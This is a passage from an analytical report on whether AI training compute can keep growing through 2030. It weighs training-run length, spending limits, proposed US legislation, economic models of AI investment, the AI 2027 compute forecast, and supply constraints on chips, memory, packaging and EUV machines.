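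These objections don't make very long training runs more likely. The longest run in the data lasted six months, and the post proposes about the same length as a rough limit until 2030. A researcher at Epoch AI disagreed more with the reason for the limit than with its length, replying that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected the upper limit to be about a year.

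A developer can make up for shorter runs by using more chips, and Google and OpenAI have already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. But the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips grows only 2.3-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, and a single developer has limited room to increase its share.

### The limit on spending

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, has made the best-known argument that money will run short. His *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) compares, at two-year intervals, the systems used to train leading models. The last two rows of the table extend the trend.

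| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | – | – | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems grew 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance contributed about 1.4-fold of that, and the rest came from spending 2.35 times as much each year. Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible" but thought a $770 billion system in 2030 probably could not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Existing technology giants show that a product mildly useful to everyone can bring in about $100 billion a year. To justify much more, AI would have to take over a large part of the paid work people now do.

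Once spending stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Several readers thought this was too pessimistic, arguing that Nvidia's profit margins are high and competition could make chips much cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which is equivalent to less than three years of price-performance improvement at 1.4-fold a year. Another reader calculated from chip supply that computing power would grow almost 1.6-fold a year if production grew 1.3-fold and chips improved 1.2-fold. Nesov reached about the same rate by assuming spending would grow 10% a year, though he expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a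 recovery, rather than steady growth. A third reader pointed out that price-performance might improve more slowly, because chipmakers would have less money for research if their sales stopped growing.

Nesov's estimates for 2026 have held up well. He expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells, or 1.0 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. His cost estimate leaves out buildings and power supply. He thought these would add about 40%, bringing the total to $31 billion to $40 billion. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, a site of similar size with 1.1 GW of power, at $35 billion.

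His assumption about company spending looks much too low. In 2025 he thought a leading AI company might build 5 GW of new data centres every two years, for $200 billion, and slowly reach 10 GW in the 2030s. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he expects leading companies to have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026, 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. At New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt, 40 GW would cost roughly $1.3 trillion.

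The newer forecast for pretraining looks like this:

| Model released in | Power used for the run | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | – |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× |

Nesov projects that training compute will grow about fourfold a year until 2029 and then about 1.7-fold a year for two years. Growth is particularly weak in 2030 because he assumes that the AI company needs its newest chips to serve customers and trains on the previous generation. He also assumes that every run lasts three months, so a company willing to train for longer could postpone the slowdown.

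Nesov's forecast for 2030 is now the same as Epoch AI's, at 10²⁹ FLOP. They disagree mainly about whether growth will continue near its old pace after that. Nesov's forecast relies on expansion that hasn't happened yet. Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch AI expects by early 2028, would have about a quarter of the computing power of the $140 billion system, so a developer would probably have to connect several sites to stay on Nesov's path.

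The basic argument about spending is still sound, because a cost that multiplies by 2.35 every year must eventually exceed what any company can pay. But the date of the slowdown depends on how much AI companies can earn, and Nesov's original estimate of that limit became outdated in less than two years.

### Legal limits

Governments could also slow growth before developers run out of chips or money. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

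The SAFE AI Act is the proposal most relevant to scaling because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, announced it in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is still a discussion draft.

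Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers could still train models of any size, but a long wait for approval would delay the revenue that pays for the next cluster. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, focused on audits, transparency and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

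Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills, even those with support from both parties. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill at that time (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

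Limits on capabilities would not necessarily limit compute, since better algorithms can also make a model more capable. The limits would also come late, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, when developers would already be building the clusters for their 2029 models.

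## The view that growth will speed up

Some researchers expect AI to make computing power grow faster than it has so far. In their view, more capable models bring in more revenue, which developers spend on chips, and AI systems eventually do part of the work of designing chips, building data centres and improving AI itself. One detailed economic model of this process implies that the world should already be investing about a quarter of its output in AI.

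### How the loop could raise growth

A loop of this kind does not necessarily speed up growth. If AI companies' revenue triples every year and they spend it all on computing, computing power grows at a steady rate, much as it has in recent years. Growth would rise above that trend only if spending grew by a larger factor each year than before, or if AI made chips improve faster.

Revenue has at times grown fast enough for that. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its spending on computing has grown more steadily, about fourfold a year since 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

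It is harder to say how much AI could speed up chip design. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the computing power a dollar buys improves by about 28% a year. By its formula, ten times as much spending on hardware research would raise this rate only to 38%, partly because money adds researchers slowly. AI could supply research labour directly, and ten times as much labour would raise the rate to about 69% on the same assumptions.

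The evidence for that last figure is weak, because the estimate of what extra researchers achieve comes from Stockfish, a chess program. Better chip designs also help only chips not yet made, whereas better software helps every chip already running.

### The case for investing a quarter of world output

GATE is Epoch AI's model of the world economy, in which an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI hardware, and research on hardware and software. The planner also divides computing power between training AI models and running them. It aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over the coming decades, giving less weight to later consumption.

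Computing power matters because it automates work. The model assumes that AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start and that the share begins to rise once effective compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upwards for better software and for extra computation when the model answers. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15% of tasks:

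**share automated = 10% + 15% × log₁₀(effective compute / 10³⁰·⁵)**

The share reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, but a training run of about 10³⁰ actual operations could be enough. Under the default assumptions, software can eventually become 10,000 times as efficient, and extra computation at inference can make a model about as capable as one trained with 300 times as much compute. A run of that size would be five times as large as the one Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

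The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth roughly $25 trillion, before any discount for the wait. The planner therefore invests long before AI produces much. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) gives a default of 20% and calls it unrealistic. Actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

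The economy may have to grow faster just for compute to stay on its existing trend. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs will eventually be unable to increase their share of the world's chips. After that, fourfold annual growth in their computing power would require AI capital spending to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 6% of world output if the economy grows at its usual rate. The planner in the GATE model would spend that much, but real investors would probably need to see faster economic growth first.

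### Which assumptions matter most

Potlogea and Ho found that the planner's certainty about the payoff affected investment more than any other assumption they tested. They first cut the returns to research by a factor of ten, because a company cannot keep all the benefits of its discoveries, and initial investment barely changed. They then also gave investors a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and investment fell from 24% of output to 15%.

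Uncertainty has this effect because most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete. In GATE, tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gain from automating the others. With the default settings, and if people stay in their old jobs, unlimited AI labour multiplies the economy's effective labour by at most 1.7 when it covers 30% of tasks and by 35 when it covers 90%. An investor who doubts that AI will get past 30% has much less reason to pay for the chips.

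The model also assumes that software can replace people in every task, including physical work that would require robots. The threshold for full automation is highly uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues allow values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a hundred-million-fold range.

For growth in chips, though, the most important assumption concerns what money can buy. GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. Suppose new hardware adds a fraction *x* of the existing computing power in a year. With the default settings, its cost, compared with an unhurried purchase, is

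**((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) / 8*x***

In the model, increasing the existing stock by half costs 3.75 times the usual price, doubling it costs 10 times, and tripling it costs 39 times. From the model's starting values, raising hardware spending 125-fold, from $200 billion to $25 trillion a year, would buy only about four times as much new computing power.

The formula probably overstates the cost of growth at today's scale. The real stock nearly tripled in 2025, and buyers paid far less than 39 times the usual price. But the formula also leaves out construction delays. In GATE, a planner who pays enough gets the computing power at once, whereas a real buyer may be unable to get a new factory by next year at any price. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, called its assumptions about the cost of growth controversial. He also thought many of its predictions might be fragile if the way people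 and AI work together changes over time, which the model does not allow for.

Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason real investment is so much lower than the planner's. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it is at least as likely that the model omits something investors can see. Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as forecasts and describes the quantities as unreliable. The model gives a good reason why investment could rise far above today's level if automation looked certain, but it is poor evidence about when that will happen.

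### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips this would take. He expected the world's stock to grow about 2.25-fold a year, 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from more silicon. He also expected the leading company's share to rise from 5–10% to 15–20% by the end of 2027, so its computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

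The table compares his forecast with estimates from Epoch AI's data. Chip counts are in H100-equivalents, shares are of all chips sold, and OpenAI stands in for the leading company.

| | Dean's forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | – |
| Leading company, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million (9%) | 1.7 million (9%) |
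| Leading company, around the end of 2026 | 5.3 million (14%) | About 7 million (14%), projected |
| Largest training run finished by late 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Dean was nearly right about the leading company's share but underestimated the world's stock. The estimate for the end of 2026 assumes that sales kept growing at their recent rate, and OpenAI's figure assumes that its computing power quadrupled again, as Epoch AI expected in May.

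Dean's forecast for training runs was much too high, at least for the models with public estimates. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly twice Grok 4's total but less than a quarter of what he expected from a run ending in February 2026. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, so a larger run may exist.

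The main reason for the gap is how companies divide their chips. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its computing power for training, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents for eight months. OpenAI apparently trained Astra on about 250,000, and probably for less time.

Dean does not forecast runaway growth in computing for *AI 2027*, though it is sometimes read that way. His largest training run grows about fivefold a year until March 2027, which is roughly the old trend. For the rest of 2027 the company keeps training the same model, and its total compute grows only about 2.5-fold a year. New chips go mainly to research experiments, whose share of the company's computing rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027.

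Automated research also improves chips only slightly. Dean expected it to raise the average speed of chips made in 2027, for a given area of silicon, from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mostly through chips designed for inference. He expected limited factory capacity to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Nearly all the acceleration in the scenario comes from better software, so training compute would not necessarily grow faster even if the forecast of automated AI research were correct.

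### How far money can shorten the wait

The main objection to the view that growth will speed up is that factories, memory plants and power stations take years to build. Erdil and colleagues cite a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. A company that started building in January 2027 could expect its first chips between August 2028 and March 2029. Customers would then have to install the chips and train models on them. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years including planning, so one whose planning began in January 2027 would be ready in 2031 or later.

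New factories funded by a surge of revenue in 2027 could therefore add little to the supply of chips until the last year or so of the decade, and factories funded by a surge in 2029 would come too late. The other suppliers have their own delays, and chips can't run without memory and electricity.

There are good reasons to expect chip production to respond to higher spending. AI companies can outbid makers of phones and computers for existing capacity to make advanced silicon, although they can take over other industries' capacity only once. Dean estimates that AI chips used only about 3% of TSMC's advanced silicon in 2023. Some steps in production also expand faster than others. Dean cites reports that capacity for high-bandwidth memory and for advanced packaging each grew 2.5-fold in 2024.

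Developers already seem to want more computing power than they can get. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. When supply is this tight, extra revenue raises chip prices before it increases the number of chips. It may also strengthen the case for new factories, but their output is years away.

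### Telling acceleration from a larger share

A lab's computing power can grow faster while the world's does not, because the lab is taking chips that others would have used. The two effects multiply:

**growth in a lab's computing power = growth in the world's stock × growth in the lab's share**

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold and the world's stock about 2.9-fold, so OpenAI's share rose about 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this rise in share accounts for 30% of OpenAI's growth.

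A few companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while, but not indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. They would have about 80% within five years. Anyone looking only at the two companies would see rapid growth throughout that time, while the rest of the world's share shrank.

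The best early sign of real acceleration would be faster growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. By You's estimate, the recent rate is 2.5-fold a year. If it rose to three- or fourfold and stayed there for at least a year, the industry would be making more computing power, whoever was buying it. A single good quarter would not be enough, because a new generation of chips can cause a temporary jump, as Google's did in 2026. Spending is a less reliable guide because higher prices can raise it even if no more chips are sold.

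Orders for factory equipment and new memory plants could signal faster growth a year or two before chip sales do. Chip sales have not yet accelerated, even though the leading labs' revenue has risen sharply.

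## Whether enough chips can be made

Factories that chipmakers have already built or started will supply most of the AI chips sold before 2030. Memory is now the scarcest part, and the two largest Korean memory makers expect shortages until at least 2028. Current plans would probably let sales of computing power grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 per year. That is slower than the recent factor of 2.5, but the world would still have several hundred million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030.

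### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, Google and most other designers do not make their own chips. They spend a year or more on a design, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and then send it to a manufacturer, nearly always TSMC.

TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, a step called lithography. It then washes away part of the chemical and etches the material this exposes. TSMC repeats this with many masks, first to form the transistors and then to add the metal wiring that connects them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a defect in any of them can ruin a die. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

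SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each HBM stack consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with connections running vertically through the silicon. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base that carries signals between them, a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

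A chip needs all of these parts, so output is limited by whichever runs out first. An H100 has one processor die and usually five working memory stacks. Suppose TSMC has 100 dies, 400 stacks and enough packaging capacity for 90 chips. It can finish only 80 chips before the memory runs out. With 50 more stacks it could finish ten more, but extra dies wouldn't help.

### What AI chips used in 2025

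Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of each part went to the four largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Part | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

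For processor wafers, the researchers divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result to cover the whole market, of which TSMC has about 90%. (The nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) For memory, they used Micron's estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so they took figures from industry analysts. They shifted each total back by some weeks to match when factories used the parts.

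Epoch AI estimated what the four designers used by starting from chip sales and adding the parts and unfinished chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then converted chips into parts using the size of each die, the share of dies that work and the amount of memory in each chip model. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

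Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Its estimate supports this fairly well for packaging, since AI chip designers used nearly all the capacity that analysts thought TSMC had. The share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they bought is weaker evidence of a shortage, because HBM has almost no other use and they would buy nearly all of it even if it were plentiful. Epoch AI also measured memory supply by the size of the market instead of by what factories could make. Prices and order books are a better guide to whether memory is scarce.

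The gap between 12% and 90% shows where more supply can come from. TSMC can make more AI processors by making fewer chips for phones and computers. Makers of packaging and HBM have hardly any other customers to take capacity from, so they have to build more capacity or, for HBM, convert lines that make ordinary DRAM.

### Processor wafers

Shifting wafers to AI is harder than one might expect from the 12% figure. In January 2026 TSMC's managers told analysts that its wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *TSMC ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 Earnings Call Transcript*. Wafers of different generations are not interchangeable, which probably explains part of the disagreement with Epoch AI. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the 5-nanometre process, but Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3-nanometre. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it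 reaches its target, but it is building several more factories for 3-nanometre.

Zhang (2026), in *TSMC earnings call*, gives the dates from the company's October results:

| Factory | Process | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Second plant in Arizona | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another in Tainan | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Second plant in Japan | 3 nm | 2028 |

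TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which adds capacity sooner than building a new factory. It expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027, but these brought in only 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so doubling them adds relatively little to the total.

In July, TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% of it for advanced processes, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its sales growth forecast for the year to 44% in October but did not change its spending plan. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect spending of about $75 billion in 2027 on average, and UBS expects $90 billion, which would be increases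 of between a fifth and a half.

Even with more money, chipmakers may not be able to buy equipment fast enough. In July TSMC saw no bottlenecks to its expansion. By October it described equipment supply as tight, although it said it had planned ahead with its suppliers.

Other manufacturers could add some capacity. Samsung has begun moving equipment into its first factory in Taylor, Texas, but it expects demand for its processes of 8 nanometres and below to exceed capacity next year (Kwon, 2026, *Samsung Electronics: next year's HBM sold out*). TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. The two sides have not reached an agreement, and TSMC insists on running any plant involved.

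### Packaging

Packaging capacity has grown fastest. According to the analysts' figures that Epoch AI used, TSMC could process 13,000–16,000 wafers a month with CoWoS packaging at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore rose about 2.6-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second.

TSMC's revenue can be used to roughly estimate its CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. In January the company said that advanced packaging had made up slightly more than 10% of its revenue in 2025 and would reach the low teens in 2026. If total revenue grows 44%, packaging revenue would grow by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9. If CoWoS capacity grew at the same rate, it would reach 110,000–130,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. But higher prices may account for some of the revenue growth, and not all advanced packaging is CoWoS.

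The packages are also getting bigger. The largest that TSMC mass-produces have five times the area a lithography machine can print at once, and TSMC is developing packages with nine and 14 times that area. A bigger package takes up more of a wafer but holds more processors and memory.

Packaging is also cheap to expand compared with making processors. TSMC plans to spend 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and a few other items combined. It is building 13 advanced factories in Taiwan over the next several years, some for processors and some for packaging. Packaging capacity nearly quintupled in two years, so it is less likely than the other steps to limit production in 2028–2030.

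### Memory

The strongest evidence for a memory shortage is the high prices buyers will pay. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TSMC's was 59%, although it is close to a monopolist in advanced chip manufacturing.

Some customers are also accepting less memory in each stack. SK Hynix said in October that customers were moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight so that they could build more AI chips from a limited supply. The same number of dies makes 50% more of the shorter stacks. Larger-capacity dies make up for much of the lost memory, according to *Demand is twice supply!* (Dong, 2026). The remaining loss would not appear in H100-equivalents, which ignore memory.

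SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, with requests for more than twice what it can supply. That description is somewhat overstated, because signed long-term contracts, which include deposits, cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim depends on orders still under negotiation. Samsung's position is easier to verify because it has finished negotiating its 2027 HBM sales and has none left. Samsung expects shortages to continue in 2028, while SK Hynix expects them to last through 2030. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, but the contracts and prices make their forecasts more credible.

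New plants will add supply slowly. *SK Hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out until 2029* (Kwon and Park, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju will reach full capacity at the end of 2026. Production at its first factory in Yongin should then increase during 2027, and the company is bringing forward construction of another plant, M17. But it will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, to avoid a glut. This staged approach makes a long shortage more likely, though finished buildings would let SK Hynix respond faster if orders kept rising.

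Samsung plans to spend 76.8 trillion won, about $58 billion, on its chip business in 2026, including its processor factories. It warned that more spending in 2027 would take time to produce any memory, because it must first put up a building, install equipment and start production. The dies in its next two generations of HBM are also larger and need more layers of metal wiring, so each wafer yields fewer of them.

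Memory output will grow much more slowly than AI chip sales have. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow about 25% in 2027, presumably measured in bits. HBM supply can grow faster if HBM takes a larger share of DRAM output. For example, if its share rose from a fifth to a quarter in a year when total output grew 25%, HBM supply would rise 56%. But memory makers have less reason to shift output to HBM than they used to, because the shortage has raised the price of ordinary DRAM too.

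### Lithography machines

New factories for both processors and memory need EUV machines. ASML (2026) expected in July to have capacity to build about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more, or about 85, in 2027. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. ASML is also cutting the time to build and test each machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same factory space could then produce roughly 40% more machines a year.

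Sterling and Vifflin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, that the July plan was supposed to ease worries about a bottleneck. But in October, ASML said its planned output for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and it was seeking an increase of more than 30% in 2028. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

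Chipmakers keep using their old machines, so lithography capacity grows more slowly than ASML's sales. If chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025, adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would bring the total to 560, growth of 23% a year. Faster machines would add a little more capacity. ASML's latest standard model is specified at 260 wafers an hour, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* mentions about 330 by 2031, an improvement of 5% a year. Newer manufacturing processes tend to use EUV for more layers, which cancels some of that gain.

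Processor and memory makers compete for ASML's machines. ASML expected its 2026 system sales to grow by more than 75% for memory and more than 25% for advanced processors, according to Statementdog's *ASML 2026 Q2 Earnings Call Transcript*. If memory keeps taking a growing share of the machines, world output of advanced processor wafers may grow by only about 20% a year.

This would hardly affect AI chips at first because they use a small part of the total. If the silicon going into AI chips grows 1.8-fold in 2026, in line with packaging, the four designers' share of advanced wafers rises from 12% to 18%. If AI silicon then grows 1.7-fold a year, their share reaches about 50% in 2029 and just over 70% in 2030.

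A share that high would be very hard to reach. AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips, and TSMC reports rising demand for both. Phone and computer makers would have to give up most of the capacity they now use. Memory is therefore likely to be the limit until about 2028. By 2029 or 2030, if memory makers have caught up, the limit will probably be how many advanced wafers the world's EUV machines and clean rooms can process.

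A chipmaker cannot do much about this at short notice. ASML takes more than a year to deliver a machine after an order, and the chipmaker needs a factory to put it in. A new factory takes four to five years from planning to production. TSMC puts the lead time for a new manufacturing process, including its development, at five to seven years. Nearly all the processes available in 2030 are therefore already in development.

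### How much better each chip will get

Epoch AI estimates that the speed of a leading AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which compounds to a factor of 110 over ten years. Two sources of this growth are poor guides to how much computing power the same amount of silicon will provide in future.

Switching to less precise numbers, from 32 bits to 8, made AI chips about four times as fast. Newer packages also contain a second die, which roughly doubles both speed and silicon. Excluding these two gains, speed grew by a factor of about 14 in ten years, or 1.3-fold a year.

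Recent progress has been slower. Each Blackwell die is about 1.26 times as fast as an H100, and Nvidia announced the two chips two years apart, so speed rose by about 12% a year. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because both chips use versions of the same TSMC process.

Better manufacturing will contribute only part of the future gains. TSMC's A14 process, due in volume production in 2028, should make chips 10–15% faster than its 2-nanometre process at the same power and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so the combined gain of about 1.35-fold works out to about 1.1-fold a year over roughly two and a half to three years. Designers can add to this by devoting more of each die to AI arithmetic.

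Lower precision offers little further gain beyond a single switch from 8 bits to 4. H100-equivalents would not include the gain from that switch, because they count only 8-bit operations.

### The growth these plans allow

Growth in the computing power sold equals growth in the amount of AI silicon multiplied by the gain in computing power per unit of silicon. The estimates below start from about 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 and 50 million sold in total by the end of that year, assuming that sales have kept to their recent trend.

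| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI silicon, growth per year | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| Gain per unit of silicon per year | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| Computing power sold, growth per year | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2030 | 400 million | 750 million | 1.4 billion |
| AI chips' share of advanced wafers in 2030 | 25% | 45% | 70% |

In the low case, HBM grows little faster than total DRAM, and chips improve only as fast as manufacturing does. The middle case is close to the example above in which HBM takes a larger share of DRAM. In the high case, packaging keeps growing at about its 2026 pace, memory keeps up, and designers match their average gain over the past decade.

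The middle case seems most likely. The memory makers' forecasts make the high case doubtful for 2027 and 2028, and by 2030 the high case needs an implausibly large share of the world's wafers. The low case probably underestimates what customers will do to get around a shortage. They are already using shorter memory stacks, and they can outbid phone and computer makers for memory and processors.

Under these plans, the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year cannot last until 2030. If better chips provide a 1.2-fold gain each year, the amount of silicon used for AI would have to grow 2.1-fold a year to sustain that rate. AI chips would then need more than 90% of the world's advanced wafers in 2029 and more than the entire supply in 2030.

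Even the low case slightly exceeds the 380 million H100-equivalents in the simplified version of Epoch AI's 2024 projection, so a slowdown in chip production would not by itself rule out a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

ASML's output is the most likely source of error in these estimates. The company raised its plans twice in 2026. It first raised its plan for 2027 from at least 80 machines in the spring to about 85 in July, and then raised its plan for 2028 by an amount it has yet to settle. Machines added in 2028 could produce chips before 2030 if chipmakers had clean rooms ready for them, but any added in 2030 would come too late.

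### Dependence on Taiwan and China's own chips

All three cases assume that production in Taiwan continues without interruption. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, and most of its factories are on the island. If production stopped for all of 2028 and then resumed a year behind schedule, the total sold by the end of 2030 in the middle case would be about 410 million H100-equivalents instead of 750 million. A war or earthquake could do much more damage, since it might destroy factories that take years to replace.

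TSMC's expansion abroad will reduce this risk slowly. The company has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including packaging plants, and is considering sites in Texas. But the Arizona schedule depends on demand, and TSMC plans only five or six factories outside Taiwan in the next several years, compared with 13 in Taiwan.

China could not replace the lost output. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate supply chain that the company built after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. They made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025 and about 4% of the computing power sold from 2022 to late 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Doubling Huawei's output would therefore add about as much to world sales as two weeks of growth at the recent pace.

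Export controls also keep advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Chinese chipmakers. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM did not go into the four big designers' chips. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new US restrictions. Such stockpiles can support production for a while but can't keep it growing.

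Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China also relies on smuggled foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of the country's computing power. Smuggling does not add to the world's supply of chips, and if TSMC's factories stopped, smuggled deliveries would run out along with everyone else's.

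## Whether the chips can be powered and housed

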